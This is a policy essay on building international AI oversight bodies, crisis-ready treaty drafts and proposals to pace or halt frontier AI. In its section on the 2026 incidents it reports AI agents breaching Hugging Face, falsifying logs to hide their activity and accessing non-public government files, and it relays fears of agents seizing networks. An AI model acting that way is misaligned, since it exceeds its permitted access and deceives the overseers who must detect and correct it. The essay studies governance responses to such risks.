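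The network could start quickly because the institutes already existed and their governments gave up no powers. But its work depends on access that governments and companies can withdraw. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The American institute has also changed its focus from safety to national security and competitiveness. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

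#### The UN panel and Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue took much longer. Guterres announced his plan for an advisory body in June 2023. The body, which had up to 39 experts, published its final report, with seven recommendations, in September 2024, according to RTR's *International Organisations and AI*. The General Assembly took almost another year to create the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's first report came three years and one month after Guterres's announcement, a slightly longer wait than the one between Eisenhower's speech and the signing of the IAEA's statute. Avoiding ratification saves little time if nearly 200 governments still have to agree on each step.

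The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, and it may inform governments but not tell them what to do. It can still comment on current events. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the panel called OpenAI's July incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a way people could lose control of AI. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Dialogue in May 2027. So far, the Dialogue gives every country a seat but meets less often than the leading companies release new models.

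#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China announced its creation a year later. It has 38 member countries, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. The organisation's stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that every founding member is a partner in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and that the organisation will also invest in infrastructure.

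The organisation's legal basis is unclear. If the founders signed an agreement that binds them once they ratify it, they made a treaty quickly rather than doing without one. The organisation did show that one powerful sponsor can gather dozens of governments within a year when membership brings them investment and technology. They would presumably have been less willing to join if membership had meant inspections. The launch also gives China less reason to accept a rival body led by Western countries.

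### A coalition or a patchwork

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who served on Guterres's advisory body, published their case for an agency in the week the Dialogue first met. They were partly answering Sam Altman, who days earlier had called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum. Chesterman and Hall thought his proposal was better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that it left out the UN. They are most concerned that private companies are developing the technology with little public oversight in any country, so they reject the idea that China is the central obstacle.

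The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would start with committed governments, scientific institutions, campaign groups and responsible companies. The proposal names Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with the interest and ability to begin. The agency could give the network of institutes a permanent home and share its expertise with poorer countries. The proposal treats American and Chinese participation as indispensable in the long run, but the agency would start without either country if necessary.

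Trager relies on trade penalties, whereas Chesterman and Hall hope that the agency will gain legitimacy over time. They want a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks, but do not explain why a reluctant company would disclose anything damaging. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest using market access as an incentive. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Losing all those markets at once would be costly for a company, and the governments would need only domestic laws to act.

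The Carnegie Endowment predicted in a March 2024 working paper that no single agency would govern AI, because the problems were too varied and rivalry between states too strong. It expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that each deal with some uses or effects of AI. Governments had followed this pattern with the internet, where the United States left most decisions to companies, the EU regulated to protect rights, and the Chinese state took control.

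Two and a half years later, that prediction looks largely right. Besides the bodies already mentioned, 46 countries belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, and UNESCO's 194 members have adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. The paper's claim that the search for a single institution had faded was less accurate. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to keep a register of serious incidents.

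Overlapping bodies can make progress faster because a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. The network of institutes could keep developing testing methods while diplomats argued at the UN. But a developer might face several sets of tests, or prefer the forum with the least demanding requirements. A serious incident could go uninvestigated if each body assumed that another was handling it. Governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing now on who receives incident reports, which would require neither a treaty nor a new organisation.

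### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal asking UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. Its signatories included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. As Hindustan Times points out, the text is not binding, does not set up an agency and does not specify which AI capabilities would prompt states to meet.

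The organisers deliberately left the form open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN system, but did not want governments to reject the idea merely because of its link with the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up. enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on the interview, adds that the signatories did not ask companies to slow down or pause.

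India, the United States, China, Britain and France stayed away from the launch of a call for an international AI agency. President Trump was promoting "Super Intelligence" at the UN that week, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). PYMNTS reported at the end of October that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, so at least eight more seem to have joined within six weeks.

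ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of the absent governments may have wanted to lead their own initiative. Seven weeks later, France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards that keep pace with their abilities. Only six countries signed at first, alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut their systems down. Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French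 safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

Britain wants to agree a pact through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in December 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which also draws on Politico. Officials describe the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, but Burnham would need American and Chinese approval. A pact concluded then would come fourteen months after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and states might still have to set up any organisation it called for.

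### What the quicker route leaves out

A sceptic could say that these bodies are quick to build only because their founders leave out whatever is difficult. The institutes' network cannot demand access to a model, the UN panel cannot set rules, and the September appeal does not bind its signatories. The lack of a treaty is an obstacle to inspection, because a declaration gives foreign officials no right to enter a data centre.

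National law can fill part of this gap. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. If ten governments gave their regulators similar powers and agreed to share the results, an international body could learn a great deal without any powers of its own. Companies would want limits on what regulators passed on, and a government could stop cooperating at any time. The arrangement would also leave out countries that passed no such law.

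Binding duties matter less than they may seem. FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, yet governments put them into law because ignoring them is expensive. North Korea has been on FATF's blacklist for years without complying, but a treaty it refused to sign would not have worked any better. The absence of the United States and China is the more serious gap, because other countries have little influence over models that American or Chinese laboratories use only internally.

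The Australian Institute of International Affairs still sees a useful role for middle powers. It argues that they cannot enforce a pause but can draft standards that Washington and Beijing would never propose to each other directly. Each rival could then accept limits that served its own interests without appearing to give way. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each side would still need a way to see that the other had used those brakes, and a standards body would probably struggle to provide one without inspections.

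Supporters of the quicker route reply that light bodies can gain power. FATF did, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments founded a year earlier, still has no power over anyone's emissions. FATF probably gained power because the largest economies wanted it to punish countries that undermined their financial rules, and were willing to use their own banks to do it. They never gave the climate panel such a job, although its first report in 1990 helped lead to the climate convention two years later. A light AI body might therefore help bring about a treaty without ever becoming a regulator.

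A body founded by declaration would gain real powers only if governments later agreed to them, so this approach postpones the hardest negotiation. It can still save time, because trained evaluators, tested methods and a working system for reporting incidents would be ready on the day a treaty took effect, as trained inspectors were when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. However, governments might point to the body as proof that they had already acted. Trager's register of computing power may be the part most worth starting early, because officials can record where chips go while manufacturers are selling them, but would struggle to find them years later.

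## Preparing now and building after a crisis

A regulator that starts with few powers might not gain stronger ones for a long time, because governments seldom restrain a valuable industry until something frightens them. Some researchers conclude that states cannot agree on a strong AI regulator before a crisis. They would use the time beforehand to draft agreements and train experts, so that governments have something sensible to sign when a crisis changes their minds.

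### Agreements kept in a drawer

Leicht recommends this approach and expects governments' shifting priorities to wreck any early treaty. He thinks international rules on AI will come from many small moments of crisis diplomacy, and suggests what might trigger one. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen or attack a country's networks. A group that all the great powers distrust might obtain a dangerous system. An arms race might become too expensive for the countries leading it, or economic disruption might drive mass migration that no country could stop at its own border.

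In each case heads of government would probably meet at short notice, with a few advisers, and settle the matter at the meeting. A detailed plan for a new agency would be little use to them. Leicht wants short proposals that each deal with one problem, written in terms familiar to the officials who would carry them out, whether they work on labour or security. Leaders should be able to adopt only some parts, and those parts should still do some good if few countries join. He would also brief countries that often host or broker talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, which might otherwise arrive knowing little about AI.

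One of Leicht's precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The victors of the First World War kept building battleships for three years after it ended. Leicht explains that they stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The American secretary of state opened the conference in November 1921 with a prepared list of ships to scrap, and delegates signed the treaty less than three months later. But the treaty capped total tonnage only for battleships and aircraft carriers, so navies competed in building large cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930.

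Leicht's closest model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia joined the US-led effort, and Iran mostly complied until President Trump withdrew in 2018. Even this reactive deal came 13 years after the world learned of Iran's secret nuclear sites. It also depended on the IAEA, whose inspectors had decades of experience and were already working in Iran. Negotiators of a similar deal on AI would have no such inspectorate.

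### What earlier shocks produced

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made the argument more fully in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a research institute in London. They studied three crises in other fields to see why some led to lasting international rules.

During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks, while the leaders of the G20 countries coordinated their plans. In April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators and monitors risks to the whole financial system. They did this without a treaty, mostly by enlarging a forum that had existed since 1999. Stricter international rules on banks' capital, known as Basel III, followed in December 2010.

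In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked files and demanded payment on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify that states should not target hospitals. However, UN experts had already written norms for cyberspace in 2015, and the permanent UN forum on the subject emerged only in 2025.

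COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and the true toll may be several times higher. Governments competed for vaccines and quarrelled over the origin of the virus. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency, but left its commitments on vaccine access and funding vague or non-binding.

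Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. COVID-19 is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because the WHO had existed for over 70 years. They answer that the WHO was weak and could not enforce anything. But the Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its standards either. The bigger difference between the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis may be that in 2008 every major economy's banks were in trouble at once and officials broadly agreed on why.

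#### Do governments move fast when they want to?

Gabriela Ramos, the former OECD official who cited the International Energy Agency, puts more weight on political will. In IPS Journal she argues that governments in past crises worked out what a new body had to do and did not wait for the perfect institutional fit. The dates support her main example. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, and 13 months later, in November 1974, sixteen oil-consuming countries signed the agency's founding agreement. The treaty entered into force only in January 1976, but the members applied it provisionally from the day they signed. They also housed the agency within the OECD, so they did not have to start from nothing.

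Ramos's tax example is less encouraging. Governments agreed on a 15% minimum corporate tax in 2021, eight years after the OECD began its project on tax avoidance. She says the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office.

#### Why some shocks lead to agreements

Three nuclear accidents show how much the type of shock matters. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 alarmed Americans but sent no significant radiation abroad. Other governments studied the accident but did not negotiate a treaty. Chernobyl, in April 1986, spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish workers detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted two treaties, one requiring states to warn others of an accident and one on emergency help. The agency had already published guidelines on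 both subjects, and the Soviet Union was a member. The treaty on warnings needed only three ratifications and took effect that October. Fukushima, in 2011, had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

| Shock | First main international result | Time taken | What states could build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973 | International Energy Agency | 13 months | The OECD |
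| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews | About 3 years | The IAEA |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on warnings and help | 5 months | The IAEA and its guidelines |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | Under 7 months | A forum of regulators |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No new body or treaty | – | Non-binding UN norms |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | The WHO |

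Shocks seem to lead to agreements most readily when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, and the main powers' interests roughly align. It also helps if a trusted institution can bring rivals together and experts have a workable remedy ready. The ozone treaty of 1987 met nearly all these conditions. Scientists had warned about chlorofluorocarbons since 1974. When they reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the UN already had a negotiating forum and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell. The conditions are a rough guide at best, because they overlap and are drawn from a handful of famous cases.

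The quick results in the table also required fairly little of states. They promised to warn one another, share oil or coordinate their regulators, and none had to admit new inspectors. The stronger inspection powers that followed the discoveries in Iraq took 13 years to reach most of the EU, even though the IAEA already existed. A crisis might therefore produce a reporting system for AI within months, but an inspectorate could still take years.

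### Draft treaties and triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments prepare several things for an AI crisis:

- **A core text.** States agree beforehand on a treaty's scope, main duties and vocabulary, and on a general approach to compliance.
- **Modules.** Separate parts cover different sectors, actors and kinds of harm, so that governments can pick those that fit the crisis and amend them later.
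- **Existing enforcers.** Bodies that already have the power to monitor or enforce rules apply the agreement, alone or alongside new ones.
- **Red lines.** States name unacceptable risks in advance. If someone crosses a line, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, a set procedure such as threat reporting begins.
- **National triggers.** Emergency powers switch on automatically under conditions fixed in law. Officials could then demand data from companies, restrict a system temporarily and alert other countries, subject to the courts.

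Some of this preparation does not require states to agree. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to market failures that AI causes, and companies could build ways to shut their systems down.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty as a precedent for preparing a text in advance. American officials had helped draft the amendment years before most governments were willing to adopt it, which shows that a draft can remain usable for years. But no sudden emergency prompted the amendment, so it is weak evidence that leaders in a crisis would use a text drafted earlier.

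The core text is harder to prepare because states must agree on their main duties beforehand, and Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry makes binding coordination on frontier AI close to impossible. They would therefore postpone decisions on enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty. A draft would save weeks of arguing over definitions, but frightened leaders would still have to negotiate those difficult terms.

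Triggers can also go out of date. A law that activated emergency powers when a model passed a particular test could be useless within a year or two, as the short life of AI benchmarks suggests. Triggers based on harm, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network, would last longer but would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

### The incidents of 2026

The AI security incidents of 2026 allow a partial test of this approach. Nearly 700 agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July, and they falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update.

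An existing institution responded quickly to the July incident. The UN's scientific panel, then about a year old, published an assessment on 21 September. It found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Governments could then discuss the breach using an account that did not come from OpenAI or a rival state.

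#### The Security Council meets

Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The meeting followed warnings that month from inside the AI industry. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). His proposal resembles the kind Leicht wants governments to have ready.

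The two leading AI powers disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

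Even so, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their summit that week to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. This was about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to agree on their hotline. But in mid-November an investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it was still unclear what counted as an incident or who would answer at each end. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), a short account of that meeting, mentions no progress on the channel.

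#### What existed by December

No new international regulator had followed by early December. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal and the French declaration had gathered signatures but bound no one. American companies had signed an agreement at the White House in September, but it relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. On 23 November António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI was changing societies faster than institutions could adapt, and urged governments to use the existing UN panel and Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for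 AI* (2026).

It is too early to call this a failure. Less than five months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Financial Stability Board did not exist either, and the International Energy Agency took over a year to set up. But the incidents of 2026 met few of the conditions that helped create earlier institutions. The cause was clear because OpenAI disclosed it, and the agents crossed borders, but the known harm was slight and the two main powers had different interests. The UN panel could explain what had happened but had no authority to draft a treaty, and no widely accepted text was ready.

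The outcome resembles Leicht's forecast, because the most concrete result was a narrow deal between two leaders at a summit. With better preparation, the leaders might have had a definition of an incident ready to adopt that day.

### If the crisis comes first

Waiting for a crisis works only if the first one large enough to move governments is also small enough to recover from. Three Mile Island was too small to produce a treaty. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could stop might do damage that no treaty could repair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that stopping the July incident is no assurance that people can control more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

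Preparation reduces this risk somewhat, because a leader with a finished draft and trained staff can act after a modest incident, while one who has to improvise may wait for a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues would still prefer states to agree before a crisis. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and recommend it because they doubt that governments will accept anything strong by then. If they are wrong, governments that wait will have taken the risk unnecessarily.

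#### Bad settlements made in a hurry

Leicht himself warns about haste. He blames the failures of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles partly on leaders who ignored experts because voters wanted to punish Germany. An AI disaster that people blamed on one country or company could produce the same desire to punish.

In a smaller case in June 2026, an emergency order affected more people than it targeted. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The order might have affected far fewer people if the company and the government had prepared a way to verify users' nationality.

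Writing rules quickly also favours the countries already involved in the process. After the 2008 financial crisis, rich countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say. Drafting rules before a crisis gives poorer countries time to take part, if they are invited.

#### Preparing for the last crisis

Governments often write rules that suit the crisis they have just been through. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO members strengthened their duties to report diseases, but those rules did not prevent the disorderly response to COVID-19 in 2020. The treaties adopted after Chernobyl covered what states should do after an accident, and a convention on reactor safety came only in 1994.

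An AI body founded in response to the 2026 incidents might concentrate on how companies isolate the systems they are testing. It would then be poorly equipped for a crisis in which someone used a downloaded model to make a pathogen. Modular agreements would help only if someone had already drafted a module that fit the crisis. Leicht therefore wants many people to plan for many kinds of crisis, even if each plan is rough.

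### What has to exist beforehand

In all the quick cases, governments responded to a crisis through existing institutions, so building early and building after a crisis are not strict alternatives. The IAEA was nearly 30 years old when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Financial Action Task Force was twelve when it wrote its rules on terrorist financing in 2001. Even if it takes a crisis to make an AI regulator possible, someone still needs to found a modest body now, and governments may not strengthen that body until a crisis occurs.

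Both groups also need to learn of incidents promptly, and governments are far from making that possible. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it.

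The American half of that system is incomplete. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one. China has stricter rules, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no single specialist agency for AI safety.

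Ramos sees the same weakness in most other countries. She thinks the Basel Committee, which wrote the bank capital rules, works well because its members do roughly the same job at home. Few governments have an AI ministry, and she says those ministries cannot investigate companies or punish them. She would give an international AI body its own technical experts to assess each country. She points to the OECD's work on bribery as a model for approving the assessments, because one country's objection cannot block a report there.

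Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the existing national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies and teams that could work across borders. They also propose that the institutes' governments rehearse a crisis together. These steps would need information from AI companies, though not a treaty. Bills that would make American developers report incidents have stalled in Congress, so federal officials still depend largely on state laws and on what the companies choose to tell them.

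## Slowing AI so that institutions can catch up

Most proposals for closing the gap between AI and its regulators would speed up the regulators, but companies and governments could also slow down AI. Even if nobody can build a regulator in less than four years, developers could make less progress in that time.

### From a pause to pacing

The first prominent call for a slowdown came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules and help governments set up regulators. If companies would not stop, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. No major laboratory stopped,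 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Six months would not have been long enough to create an international regulator. Guest's central estimate for negotiating an agreement is four years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But this argument covers only technical research. Governments could have used the extra time to hire experts and negotiate, whatever the models were like.

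By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic said in June it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause dangerous AI work. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

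On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

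The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter wanted the ability to slow AI later and did not call for a slowdown that summer, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. So people could sign even if they disagreed about when AI should be slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, although OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

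Amodei went further in his September essay, wanting companies to slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

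Amodei calls his plan "pacing the frontier". Companies would go on training models, but they would take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
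3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He hopes this would delay the most dangerous capabilities by a year or two.

Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis briefly endorsed the proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*), but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Delaying a release would keep a model away from criminals, but the company could still use it to design the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

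#### What the companies did next

Amodei's first step took only weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November. These evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot make it slow down.

Progress on the second step has been weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. None of these promises limits how fast the companies develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, as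 Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. To set those limits, legislators would have to decide how to measure speed, which is difficult because different measures can rank the same models differently, as Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models showed.

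### A draft agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, wants a halt that could last for decades. Its staff have written a treaty text for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

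| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Smaller training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 operations |
| Keeping chips at an unmonitored site | No more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) |
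| Moving larger clusters to declared sites | Within 120 days of entry into force |

The agreement's main limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of the estimated compute used for GPT-4, so nobody could train another model on the scale of GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

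The limits on training and on chips work together. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A small group with unmonitored chips would therefore find it impractical to train a banned model.

That protection would disappear if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years, a capability that had needed 10^24 operations would need 81 times fewer, and the same 16 chips could finish in nine days. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found, the chips would finish in less than 14 hours.

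The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. The institute's researchers admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

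#### Who would run it

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. If waiting would endanger security, the body's director could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about 14% in 30 days. The director could therefore keep up with better algorithms much more easily than members could under the ozone treaty's procedure, which takes over a year.

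However, either country could let an emergency change lapse by refusing to approve it. The council could also amend the treaty itself without asking the other members, which would avoid the long wait for ratifications but give those countries little reason to feel that the agreement is theirs. The draft would let them own large AI clusters under supervision, a permission that non-members would lose. If a country inside or outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

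Part of the draft already looks out of date. It controls how people train models much more than how they use them, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models could do so by October 2026. A halt that began now would require monitoring what companies ask their existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive and possibly infeasible.

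### The circularity objection

Another obvious objection to the draft is that an international slowdown requires an international agreement, and agreements take years. Governments would therefore need the extra time before a slowdown could provide it.

This is a strong objection to the institute's full agreement, which would require intrusive inspections, access to trade secrets and the consent of two rivals. The draft accepts that the political will does not exist yet and suggests approaching the agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and shared information. Supporters of a slowdown have three replies that might shorten the wait.

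#### Two states instead of 190

A first agreement would need only the United States and China, which would simplify ratification because no other country could hold it up. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after 30 years because 44 specific states must all ratify it first.

It might not shorten the negotiations, though. In Guest's data, nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow took longer on average than multilateral agreements since 1945. Scher and colleagues note that START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

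#### Acting before there is a treaty

Companies and national governments can act before there is an international agreement. Amodei concedes that laws take time and wants companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A national law would take longer than a voluntary standard but would not need any foreign government's consent. Since recent frontier models have all been American, a law in the United States could slow the whole frontier for a while.

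That period would probably be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

A rival would take somewhat longer to catch up during a slowdown than during a halt. If American companies halved their pace while a rival six months behind continued at full speed, the rival would draw level after twelve months. It might take longer in practice, because Chinese laboratories save a lot of time by following American work and would have less of it to follow.

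So the plan can survive this objection if each measure gains enough time to put the next one in place. A year of American restraint might be enough to negotiate a narrow deal with China, since New START took about a year to negotiate. That deal might then hold for the couple of years governments would need to bring in other countries. But the plan fails if any stage takes longer than the previous one allows, and a year is very short for talks between governments that have never agreed to inspect each other's AI companies.

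#### Inspectors instead of new technology

Some sceptics think verification would cause the longest delay. Countries want proof that others are complying, but they do not want to reveal their companies' secrets. Devices that could monitor chips without exposing what they compute are not yet reliable enough to resist a determined government, and developing ones that are might take years.

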